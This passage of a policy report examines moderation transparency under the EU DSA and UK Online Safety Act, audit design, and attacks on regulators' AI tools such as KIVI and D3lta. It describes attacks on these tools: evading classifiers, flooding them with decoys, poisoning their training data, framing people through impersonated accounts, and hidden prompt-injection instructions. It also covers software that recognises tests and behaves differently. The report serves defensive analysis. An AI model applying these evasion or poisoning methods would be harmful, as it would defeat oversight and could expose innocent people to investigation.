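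Computer security has a precedent for publishing weaknesses after a delay. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. A similar deadline would suit a classifier that fails on inverted colours, but would work less well for abuse scattered through friendly text, because there may still be no fix when the deadline arrives. In that case, the platform could publish the attack success rate and withhold the examples.

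### Who should see what

A platform can sort its information by how much an attacker would gain from it and who needs it to check the platform's work. One reasonable division is:

| Information | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules, the kinds of software in use, and whether software made a decision | Everyone | Users need it to appeal, and attackers gain little |
| Recall and false positive rate, by language and type of content | Everyone | It shows which users get poor protection |
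| Overall attack success rate, and weaknesses the platform has fixed | Everyone | It shows whether defences are improving |
| Samples of posts with the platform's decisions | Vetted researchers | They can check the decisions, but the posts contain personal data |
| Test posts, with results for each kind of alteration | Vetted researchers, in confidence | They can repeat the test, but an attacker could copy what worked |
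| Current thresholds, unfixed weaknesses and the signals that expose fake accounts | Regulators and auditors | Attackers could use them at once |

The second row is the most debatable, because if a platform publishes low recall for Maltese, some attackers will start writing in Maltese. But people who read Maltese can already see that abuse stays up, and publishing the figure gives the platform more reason to improve. The DSA requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language.

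The law already uses something like these levels. A very large platform may cut passages that would create significant security vulnerabilities from its public audit and risk reports, but it must send regulators the full versions and explain the cuts. In Britain, Ofcom expected the largest services to send it their latest risk assessment records by October 2026 and publish only summaries by November, according to Inforrm's *Law and media round up 13 July 2026* (2026). Ofcom's codes now also ask some services to write a crisis protocol, which they do not have to publish, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

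A court can make a platform's breach public without revealing how its detection systems work. In Australia, X Corp admitted breaching a reporting duty under the country's Online Safety Act. The Federal Court ordered it to pay a penalty of A$650,000 and A$100,000 towards the regulator's costs, but restricted access to annexes about the company's detection and prevention systems (Sprintlaw's *Selected cases*).

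Regulators also withhold information. In March 2026 a judge backed Ofcom's refusal to disclose details of its meetings with large platforms (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK’s Ofcom wins legal challenge over secrecy surrounding meetings with Big Tech*). Clean Up The Internet, the campaign group that brought the case, said it would appeal. Companies will probably tell a regulator more about their weaknesses if they trust it to keep the details private. This is a much weaker reason to withhold the date and subject of a meeting, which would help the public judge how closely a regulator supervises a company.

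### Five error rates for one classifier

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but doesn't define either term. Since early 2026 platforms have had to use a common template from the Commission, which makes the figures easier to find. The figures are comparable only if companies count the same kind of mistake in the same kind of sample.

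The earlier example of 10 million posts shows how much the definition matters. The classifier caught 95,000 violating posts, missed 5,000 and wrongly flagged 19,800 permitted ones. Suppose the platform removes everything flagged, a tenth of the people who lost permitted posts appeal, and all of them win. The platform could then report any of these as its error rate:

| Definition | Calculation | Error rate |
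|---|---|---|
| Permitted posts that the classifier wrongly flagged | 19,800 ÷ 9,900,000 | 0.2% |
| All posts that it misjudged | 24,800 ÷ 10,000,000 | 0.25% |
| Removals that the platform reversed on appeal | 1,980 ÷ 114,800 | 1.7% |
| Violating posts that it missed | 5,000 ÷ 100,000 | 5% |
| Removals that were wrong | 19,800 ÷ 114,800 | 17.2% |

The share of removals reversed on appeal is easy to calculate because platforms already record appeals. But a platform can lower it without making fewer mistakes, by making its appeal form harder to find. The rate also barely reflects evasion, because advertisers don't appeal when a platform leaves their forbidden advertisements up. In the attack described earlier, which more than doubled the number of missed posts, it would rise only from 1.7% to 1.8%.

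A vague definition can make a statistic hard to interpret. York and McSherry open the second part of their series on automated moderation with an example from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. Politico reported in 2021 that, according to the documents, Meta's software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77 of every 100 Arabic posts the software deleted were non-violent, which would be a terrible result. Read literally, though, it means that the software deleted 77 of every 100 non-violent Arabic posts. That would be a very different problem, and it is hard to believe of a service that millions of people used in Arabic.

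YouTube publishes a figure that better captures successful evasion, an estimate of the share of all views that went to videos breaking its rules. Its reviewers make the estimate by examining a random sample of viewed videos. For the last quarter of 2020, it was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. A disguised video that the classifier passed still counts if a reviewer recognises it. But the figure combines disguised videos with undisguised ones that YouTube missed. Reviewers could record whether each violating video looked deliberately altered, and YouTube could publish that share separately.

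Outsiders can also compare a company's disclosures with each other. The DSA requires platforms to submit their individual moderation decisions, with reasons, to a public database. In *The Digital Services Act Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million decisions that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' transparency reports. Much of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. These findings are good evidence that regulators should check a company's report against another source before accepting it. They don't strongly suggest dishonesty, because the companies were new to the database.

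### X's targets for reviewing reports

X's first quarterly report to Ofcom shows that what a platform discloses depends heavily on what the regulator asks it to measure. On 15 May 2026, Ofcom accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content that British users report through X's dedicated tool (Ofcom, 2026). X promised to review these reports within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Both targets apply over three months, and X must send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

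X met the targets in the first quarter, according to its own figures. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported on 14 October that Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively X removed illegal content. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* adds that the same material seemed to be returning to the platform, and that Ofcom would check X's figures with its own tests.

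There is no contradiction between X's results and Ofcom's concern, because the targets cover how quickly X reviews a report and not whether it decides correctly. A company could meet them by rejecting every report within an hour. It could also meet them while leaving some people waiting for days. If X reviewed 850 of 1,000 reports after 10 hours and the other 150 after 100 hours, the average would be:

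0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 100 = 23.5 hours

Both targets would be met, although 150 reports had waited more than four days. If those reports were about the disguised posts, which often take longer to understand, the published averages would not show it. The figures also exclude anything not reported through the British tool.

Ofcom could get more useful evidence by asking X to have a second team review a random sample of its decisions, including rejected reports, and to count how often removed material returned in altered form. In May, Ofcom said it would do its own large-scale analysis of how quickly and effectively X and other platforms deal with illegal hate and terrorist content once they know about it. That analysis should be more informative than the quarterly averages if Ofcom chooses the sample itself.

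### The High Court ruling on Ofcom's data demands

Ofcom can legally require platforms to disclose information instead of relying on voluntary commitments. In February 2026 it sent Meta, TikTok and X binding notices demanding detailed moderation figures, including how many posts each company had removed or made less visible and how many users had been exposed to harmful content. All three companies went to court in response.

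At the hearing in October, the companies called the demands "extremely onerous", according to Law360's *Ofcom Data Demand Exceeds Its Powers, Tech Giants Say*. X said its notice was the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and that complying would cost millions of pounds. The High Court dismissed the challenge on 30 October, The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reported. The companies had failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

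*Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026) reports on the first legal test of Ofcom's power to demand data under the Online Safety Act. Meta said it was disappointed and that gathering information on this scale went beyond what was necessary or proportionate. TikTok said it was considering the judgment.

The companies' concern about the burden of disclosure is reasonable, because engineers who spend months extracting figures can't spend that time improving a filter, and a regulator can ask for more data than it has staff to analyse. But a company could make any demand look disproportionate by keeping its records in a form that is hard to search. The number of users exposed to harmful content is also much more useful to Ofcom than a count of removals, because a platform can remove more posts every month while also missing more disguised ones.

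The exposure figures will also have a gap, because a company can easily count the views of posts it later removed, but not those of disguised posts it never found. To estimate those views, it has to review a random sample of viewed posts, as YouTube does. Ofcom should therefore ask how each company produced its figures before comparing them.

Besides requesting figures, Ofcom can require a company to demonstrate its systems or run a test while Ofcom staff watch remotely. It can also require a report from an outside expert, interview employees and inspect premises in Britain. Without a warrant, it normally has to give at least seven days' notice of an inspection. This notice is fine for examining records, but it could give a company time to adjust a filter. A senior manager can be prosecuted if the company ignores an information notice.

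Small overseas companies have less to fear from ignoring a regulator's notice. Ofcom fined the pornography site Xgroovy £30,000 for not answering one, plus £200 a day until the site replied or until 3 November, whichever came first, according to Reed Smith's tracker. The daily penalty could total about £12,000, which may be less than a damaging answer would cost.

*Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, reported that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and they paid £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. Ofcom can't ask a court to block a site merely for an unpaid fine. Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, partly because they often have British assets that Ofcom could pursue. Information notices are therefore likely to work best on the companies that fought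 them in court.

### What a DSA audit can find

Article 37 of the EU's DSA requires every very large platform to pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

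An auditor may be more lenient with a company that pays it. To reduce this risk, the DSA bans fees that depend on the audit's result. It also bars auditors that have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months or have audited it for more than ten consecutive years. These rules remove some obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors still have an incentive to please the company so that it hires them again the next year.

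The detailed audit rules, which the Commission published in 2024, require a "reasonable" level of assurance. Auditors can examine documents and internal controls, and test algorithms directly. The rules also require them to consider the risk of reaching the wrong opinion, which has three parts. Accountants often multiply these together:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

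Inherent risk is the chance that something is wrong before any checks. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. If a classifier has a 50% chance of containing a serious weakness, the company's checks have a 40% chance of missing it and the auditor has a 25% chance of missing it too, there is a 5% chance that the weakness exists and goes undetected.

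That calculation assumes the company reports its checks honestly. If the company may be hiding what it finds, the auditor should treat control risk as 100%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor's chance of missing the weakness has to fall from 25% to 10%. For a fault that appears in 1% of decisions, this means checking about 230 randomly chosen decisions instead of 138. The extra work is modest, but it is difficult to get a sample that the company hasn't influenced.

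An audit can also confirm that figures are correct without showing that they are useful. In 2022, before DSA audits began, Meta published an assessment by the accounting firm EY of the figures in its report on enforcing its own rules. EY concluded that Meta had stated the figures fairly and that its internal controls worked. This gave outsiders a reason to trust the figures, but verifying the number of posts removed does not show how many disguised posts stayed up.

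A DSA auditor can confirm that a platform has a red team and a written testing policy without learning whether the defence works. To find out, the auditor would have to measure the attack success rate using alterations it chose itself. It would also have to explain what result is good enough, since the DSA sets no limit.

Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, found that regulators still depended on companies to flag potential problems more than two years after the DSA came into force. The first EU report on systemic risks mostly summarised what platforms and outside groups had said. Regulators expected data access to add information beyond the platforms' own reports.

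### Getting the data directly

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), regulators can demand the data they need to check a very large platform's compliance, and can require the platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to non-public data if they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. The rules for these applications took effect on 29 October 2025.

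A study of how often altered posts evade moderation would fit this purpose well. But a platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if access would create significant security vulnerabilities, and a company could raise this objection to almost any study of attacks. A platform that objects must propose another way to provide suitable data, so the regulator needn't choose between full access and none. For example, researchers could study decisions from an old version of the classifier inside a secure computer system.

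Researchers can also request access to data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, but platforms have not always cooperated. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing such access and for breaches involving its blue checkmarks and advertising archive.

Under Article 69 of the DSA, the Commission can inspect a company's premises when it suspects a breach. The DSA does not require advance warning. Inspectors can copy records, demand explanations of algorithms and data handling, and bring outside experts. Under Article 72, the Commission can also order access to databases and algorithms to monitor compliance without visiting the company. It can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for supplying misleading information.

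In January 2025 the Commission asked X for access to some of the company's technical interfaces so that its staff could examine moderation and the spread of accounts directly. It also ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of the year. Regulators may need such records to determine how the software worked months before they inspected it.

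### When a company recognises the test

A regulator with full access can still get a false picture if the company behaves differently during a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

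Moderation software could do something similar. A platform could apply a lower threshold to posts from a regulator's accounts or send them to its best reviewers. This could also happen without any intent to cheat, for example if employees give an auditor's test posts extra attention to avoid embarrassment.

In December 2025, Reuters reported, based on internal Meta documents, how Meta responded when regulators in Japan used its public Ad Library to look for scam advertisements. Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to Reuters, Meta later used this tactic in other countries. A Meta spokesperson replied that the tactic was not misleading, because removing scams from the library also removed them from Meta's platforms.

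Meta is right that each deletion protected people from a real scam, but when it chooses what to delete based on what regulators search for, the library becomes a poor measure of the whole problem. Suppose there are 1,000 scam advertisements and the regulator's usual searches find 200 of them. If the company deletes those 200, the regulator's count falls by 100%, but the total number of scams falls by only 20%. The regulator could have avoided this by examining a random sample of all advertisements and choosing new search terms each time.

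*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) uses mathematics to study audits that a company can manipulate. An auditor asks the company's model to classify some items and records the answers. The company may then switch to any other model of the same type that gives the same answers to those items. The auditor wants a conclusion that holds after any such switch.

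If ten posts are ranked from least to most suspicious-looking, and the model can only remove every post above some point in the ranking, an auditor may be able to work out the result for all ten by asking about two well-chosen posts. For example, if the fifth post passes and the sixth doesn't, then the first five pass and the other five don't, and no permitted switch can change those results.

Now suppose the model is flexible enough to give any answer to any post. The auditor checks four of the ten posts, and the model judges all four correctly. After the switch, it could misjudge any number of the other six, so its overall error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. The range would be the same whichever four posts the auditor checked.

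Godinot and colleagues prove a general version of this for properties such as whether a model treats two groups equally. If the model can fit any data, no method of choosing questions can do better than random sampling. Their experiments confirm that large, flexible models are especially hard to audit. Modern moderation models are much closer to these than to a single cut-off, so an auditor can't expect well-chosen questions to make up for a company changing its software afterwards.

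### Tests that are harder to cheat

The simplest remedy is to audit decisions that the model has already made. If an auditor draws 1,000 random posts from last month's log, the platform can't change how its model treated them, and it couldn't have known at the time which ones the auditor would pick. The sample should include posts that the model passed, and people who don't work for the platform should judge the posts without seeing the platform's decisions.

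A company could still edit the log before handing it over. To make such edits detectable, it could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every night. Unlike the perceptual fingerprints used for pictures, this kind changes completely if anyone alters a single entry. The regulator would hold only a short string of characters and no user data. If it later requested the log, it could recalculate the fingerprint to check whether the company had changed anything.

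The fingerprint can't reveal entries that were false or missing from the start, so the regulator also needs concealed test accounts. Its staff can submit posts through these accounts, record what happens and later look for the same posts in the log. Suppose the company leaves out a random 5% of its decisions. The chance that 100 test posts would all appear anyway is:

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The regulator would therefore almost certainly notice. If the company leaves out only certain posts, such as those in Maltese, the regulator can notice only if the test posts include some of them.

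Concealed tests are already part of DSA enforcement. The Commission's July 2025 preliminary findings against Temu relied partly on a mystery shopping exercise, in which testers bought products as ordinary customers would. Testing moderation is harder because the testers have to post something that the platform ought to remove. To test hash matching, a regulator can post harmless pictures whose fingerprints a child protection hotline has added to its list without telling platforms which ones they are. To test text moderation, it could make its posts visible only to accounts it controls, though a platform may moderate posts with small private audiences differently.

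The regulator's accounts also have to look ordinary. If a government office creates fifty accounts on the same morning and none has any friends, the platform could easily recognise them. The regulator should open accounts gradually, use them for everyday activity and retire any that the platform identifies. This takes staff time and adds fake accounts to the platform, so a senior official should approve each exercise and limit how long the accounts stay open.

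To find out whether a company moderates differently when it knows it is being tested, the regulator can randomly divide 400 altered posts equally between an announced test and a concealed one. If 5 of the 200 announced posts get past moderation and 30 of the 200 concealed ones do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company may be cheating, but there are other possible explanations. The concealed posts might have come from a verified account, which the platform could reasonably trust more, or arrived on a night when few reviewers were working. The regulator should make the accounts and timing as similar as possible, and ask the company to explain any remaining gap before accusing it.

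Regulators should also test the product that people use. A recent Ofcom study of search tools found links to pornography without apparent age checks in 20.3% of relevant searches. Reed Smith points out that the study used developer interfaces rather than the consumer products, so it doesn't directly measure what children see. A moderation test that sends posts straight to a classifier has the same limitation.

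Comparing independent sources can reveal honest mistakes as well. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. By then, academics had been using the incomplete data for many months.

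## AI tools that regulators use themselves

Some regulators search the internet for illegal content themselves, and they use AI because there is too much for their staff to read. Attackers could fool these tools with the same methods that work on a platform's filter, but the consequences can be worse, because an innocent person might face an investigation rather than just the removal of a post.

### How KIVI works

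All 14 of Germany's media authorities, which supervise private broadcasters and enforce youth protection rules online, use a tool called KIVI. The Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia's *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech* reports that the Berlin company Condat began developing KIVI for the authority in 2020. The tool has been in regular use since 2021, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Effective media supervision on the net*.

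KIVI searches public websites and social media by keyword and link, and copies what it finds. If a page looks suspicious, the tool follows its links to other pages, as the state government of Schleswig-Holstein explained to its parliament in *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026). KIVI covers more than 10,000 profiles and websites a day.

For each suspicious item, KIVI suggests a type of violation, such as hate speech or pornography. Staff can keep disturbing pictures blurred until they choose to look. An employee then checks whether the suspicion is justified and, if so, passes the case to the legal team. Otherwise the employee returns it to the tool, which learns from the mistake. People therefore decide whether content is illegal and what to do about it, but they won't see a post that KIVI misses unless someone complains or they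 find it by hand.

By 2025, North Rhine-Westphalia's authority, the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, had used KIVI to check more than 11,600 violations and report them to the federal police, roughly seven a day, according to its own brochure (2025). Bavaria's authority, the BLM, checked nearly 10,000 online cases in 2025, about 8,500 of them for hate speech (*Newsletter März 2026*, 2026). KIVI didn't find all of these, but the BLM credits it with a large share of the cases involving possible crimes.

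These totals are evidence that staff use the tool, but not that it is accurate. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Germany's youth media protection commission linked more effective supervision to KIVI and to cooperation with the police. Better searching can raise the number of cases even if the amount of illegal content stays the same. To judge KIVI's accuracy, outsiders would need to know how many flagged cases staff reject and how many illegal posts the tool misses. The authorities could easily publish the first figure, because staff already return rejected cases to the tool.

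Belgium's audiovisual regulator, the CSA, was also using KIVI by February 2024, according to *German Government Now Exporting Anti-Porn Surveillance Tool* (2024), published by the anti-censorship website Melon Farmers. The article is hostile to the tool and relays reporting by the German news site netzpolitik.

### A French tool that looks for coordination

VIGINUM, a French government service founded in 2021, looks for foreign interference in online debate. It isn't a regulator and doesn't order platforms to remove posts, but its findings can embarrass the people it names. One of its tools, D3lta, compares pairs of posts by meaning, wording and language. Two posts with nearly the same wording may be copies. Two with the same meaning but different wording may be paraphrases, or translations if the languages differ.

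Many such pairs can be a sign that one group is behind the posts. They can also appear when thousands of people repeat a slogan they like, so an analyst needs other evidence before calling a campaign foreign or fake. VIGINUM has published D3lta's code, so both researchers and attackers can test it on their own computers.

### Hiding from the search

People can evade a keyword search by using coded words, as Chinese activists do on Weibo. A website can also detect an automated visitor and show it a harmless page. Fraudsters have long done this to search engines and security scanners. There appears to be no public record of either method defeating KIVI, and no published test of how often altered posts get past it.

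Providers have evaded the German authorities after detection. The BLM reports that they got around its blocking orders by putting identical copies of their sites at new addresses. Recent changes to the law make those copies easier to block through a faster legal procedure, whereas a better classifier would have made little difference.

D3lta is vulnerable to a different kind of evasion, in which a campaign uses a language model to write 500 posts that support the same candidate for 500 different reasons. The tool would then find few pairs of similar posts. OpenAI has reported since 2024 that influence operations use its models to write posts and comments, but these reports don't show whether the method has worked against VIGINUM.

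### Decoys that exhaust staff

An attacker can also publish large numbers of harmless posts that look illegal. KIVI follows links from suspicious pages, so one such page could lead it to hundreds of others that the attacker has prepared.

A planned privacy rule could make this attack more effective. The German states intend to sign a treaty by January 2027 that would regulate tools like KIVI from August 2027. The draft in Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) requires authorities to delete the personal data in an unconfirmed case within 30 days, even if nobody has checked the case by then.

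Suppose staff can check 100 cases a day, KIVI normally finds 80 and attackers add 200 decoys. The backlog then grows by 180 cases a day. If staff work in order of arrival, cases that arrive from about the seventeenth day onwards would have to wait more than 30 days. Staff would then reach only 100 of each day's 280 cases, and the share they miss would include:

80 × 180 ÷ 280 ≈ 51 ordinary cases a day

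KIVI might find the same posts again, but they would join the same queue. The deletion rule is still right, because a public authority shouldn't keep files on people's political opinions without a finding that they did anything wrong. The authority has to deal with the queue rather than change the rule.

Matriochka, a pro-Russian campaign that VIGINUM described in June 2024, used decoys against journalists and fact-checkers by pressing them to verify a stream of false stories. Nobody appears to have documented a similar campaign against KIVI.

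Attackers could also use decoys to poison the tool. They might put a coded insult into thousands of innocent posts, which staff would correctly dismiss. If KIVI learned from those dismissals that the phrase was harmless, it could miss real hate speech containing it. Nelson and colleagues poisoned their spam filter in much the same way, using messages that the owner had labelled correctly. The draft treaty restricts training on personal data, but this wouldn't prevent the attack because the phrase would remain after anonymisation.

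### Planting evidence against someone

Suppose a rival opens an account with a rose grower's name and photograph and uses it to post a swastika in praise of the Nazis, which is a crime in Germany. KIVI finds the post, and an employee correctly concludes that it is illegal but wrongly attributes it to the grower, because the swastika image doesn't show who posted it. A hijacked account can lead to the same error.

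German police sometimes search people's homes over illegal posts, so the grower could suffer serious harm before anyone found out that the account was fake. The BLM passed 63 cases to prosecutors in 2025. Prosecutors can ask a platform for account data, but the authority should warn them if it hasn't confirmed who controls the account.

Both parts of this attack have precedents. The Vietnamese network that Meta removed in 2021 impersonated its targets, and in "swatting" attacks, callers make false emergency reports to get armed police sent to a victim's home. There doesn't seem to be a public case involving KIVI. Attackers could also mislead D3lta's users by having hundreds of fake accounts copy a real campaigner's slogan, so that the campaigner appears to belong to a foreign operation.

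### Hidden instructions

The authorities' descriptions of KIVI don't mention a language model, so prompt injection is only a possible risk. It may become more relevant, since Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Beschluss der 42. Sitzung der Medienkommission* (2026) records a January decision to commission further development of the tool, but it doesn't specify what will change.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably, a form of prompt injection. A regulator that uses a language model to sort posts could be attacked in the same way. It would notice a false alarm when an employee opened the case, but it might never notice an illegal post that the model had dismissed.

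### What public power requires

A public authority needs a legal basis to collect information about people, and the supervision tool KIVI handles very sensitive information. Medienanstalt Rheinland-Pfalz's privacy notice, *Datenverarbeitung beim Einsatz des Aufsichtstools "KIVI"*, lists political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation among the data it covers. The regulator relies on provisions of EU data protection law that allow processing for public tasks and, for sensitive data, for substantial public interests.

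The authorities currently base their use of KIVI on their general power to supervise online services. That may be sufficient, but a person reading the law that grants this power couldn't tell that software might copy their posts and follow their links. The states' broadcasting commission wanted more specific rules because the tool is used in an area sensitive for fundamental rights, according to Rundfunkkommission der Länder's *Synopse mit Blick auf mögliche medienrechtliche Anpassungen* (2025).

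The draft treaty would add several safeguards. A person would have to check each suspected violation without delay, and the authorities couldn't search for specific individuals by their personal data. Before using the tool, the authorities would have to assess its effects on data protection and validate it, and they would have to revalidate it regularly. They would also have to document its use, keep records showing who entered, changed or removed personal data, and publish an annual report on the main results.

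The draft treaty would also let the authorities' tools examine content behind access restrictions, whereas the privacy notice limits KIVI to publicly accessible sources. This could help the authorities check a pornography site with an age gate, but the wording isn't limited to such sites.

In *Diskussionsentwurf der Rundfunkkommission der Länder zur Anpassung des Medienstaatsvertrags*, VAUNET, which represents private broadcasters, welcomed a legal basis for regulators to use AI but criticised the June 2025 version. It wanted the law to let only people decide whether a violation exists, including before an authority first contacts a provider. It also asked lawmakers to exclude AI tools run by outside companies, mainly to keep its members' programmes out of those companies' training data. Excluding these tools would give fewer outsiders access to sensitive data, but it could also prevent a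 regulator from buying a tool that resists attacks better than its own.

VAUNET also wanted authorities to explain how much the software had influenced each decision. The 2026 draft requires them to tell the affected provider that they used it, which is less useful to someone trying to challenge a mistake. The rose grower needs to know which post KIVI found, what the employee concluded and why the authority thinks the account is hers.

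Even the disclosure duty may not cover most of what the authorities do. In 2025 the BLM made 1,967 reports through notification procedures but opened only 164 formal proceedings against content providers. The draft requires disclosure "im Rahmen von Aufsichtsmaßnahmen" (in the course of supervisory measures), and it isn't clear whether a report to a platform counts as such a measure. If it doesn't, the platform could remove a post without its author learning that a public authority's software had found it. Platforms may also be reluctant to reject a report from an authority, as with the proposed role for Frontex.

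People can ask an authority what data it holds about them, object to its use, complain to a data protection supervisor and challenge a formal order in court. These rights are of limited use to someone who doesn't know KIVI has copied their post, so a supervisor also needs to inspect the tool without waiting for a complaint. The *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz* (Datenschutzaufsicht bei der Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, 2025) reports that the supervisor for North Rhine-Westphalia's media authority had one full-time post and had to postpone unprompted inspections. She received no complaints about the authority in the year to May 2025, but that is weak evidence that it made no mistakes.

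### Are these tools high-risk?

KIVI is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act when a media authority uses it. The Act's list of sensitive uses doesn't include media supervision. The list's law enforcement heading covers certain uses by or on behalf of bodies that prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, such as assessing the reliability of evidence or profiling people during an investigation. Media authorities mainly enforce administrative rules, and the BLM hands suspected crimes to prosecutors.

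The separation isn't complete, though. The federal police also sent the BLM 1,132 suggestions for removing content in 2025, which staff recorded in KIVI. The heise online article *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by "trusted flaggers"* lists the media authorities among the three main sources of the 36,015 reports that the police received between early 2024 and mid-2025. If an authority ran searches at the request of the police to profile suspects, the tool could well fall under the law enforcement heading.

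A police force's own search tool isn't automatically high-risk. Software that only finds posts containing a banned symbol may not count as high-risk, but software that estimates whether a post's author will commit a crime is much more likely to. The requirements for high-risk systems, including resistance to attack, don't apply until December 2027.

Germany also had trouble deciding who should supervise sensitive AI. In September 2025, the German states' data protection authorities objected in *Scharfe Kritik von Landesdatenschutzbehörden* (2025) to a federal plan to give part of this supervision, including in high-security areas, to the Federal Network Agency. They argued that the AI Act had already assigned it to them. The federal bill was still under discussion in August 2026.

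### The standard regulators should meet

A regulator using KIVI should meet at least as strict a standard for wrongful accusations as a large platform because, unlike a platform, it can have someone prosecuted. This holds even if the regulator accepts more missed posts, which the platform or a member of the public may still find. There is a reasonable argument for otherwise testing KIVI less than a large platform's filter, since KIVI can't remove anything and a small authority can't afford the audits that the DSA requires of Facebook.

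This also affects the German authorities' credibility. The draft treaty would have them supervise certain AI systems that media companies use for journalism or advertising. An authority that asks a broadcaster how it tested its software should be able to answer the same question about KIVI. The treaty's duty to "validate" the tool doesn't specify any test against deliberate attacks, so the authorities should add one to the joint rules they have to write.

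A regulator could adopt these controls without waiting for a new law:

- Have outside testers try altered posts, decoys and fake accounts before the tool goes into use and after major changes. Publish the attack success rate and the share of suspicions that staff reject.
- Group near-identical cases so that one employee can dismiss hundreds of decoys together. Put threats to life first, and check a random sample of the remaining cases before they expire.
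- Confirm who controls an account before taking action against a person. If only the police can find out, tell them that the identity is unconfirmed.
- Keep suspicious clusters of rejected cases out of the training data until a second person has looked at them, and keep an earlier version of the tool in case someone has poisoned the current one.
- Don't let a language model close a case or send a report by itself. Have people check a sample of what it dismisses.
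- Keep enough trained staff to work without the tool for at least a week, using complaints and manual searches. They should practise this once or twice a year, and compare what they find by hand with what the tool found in the same places.
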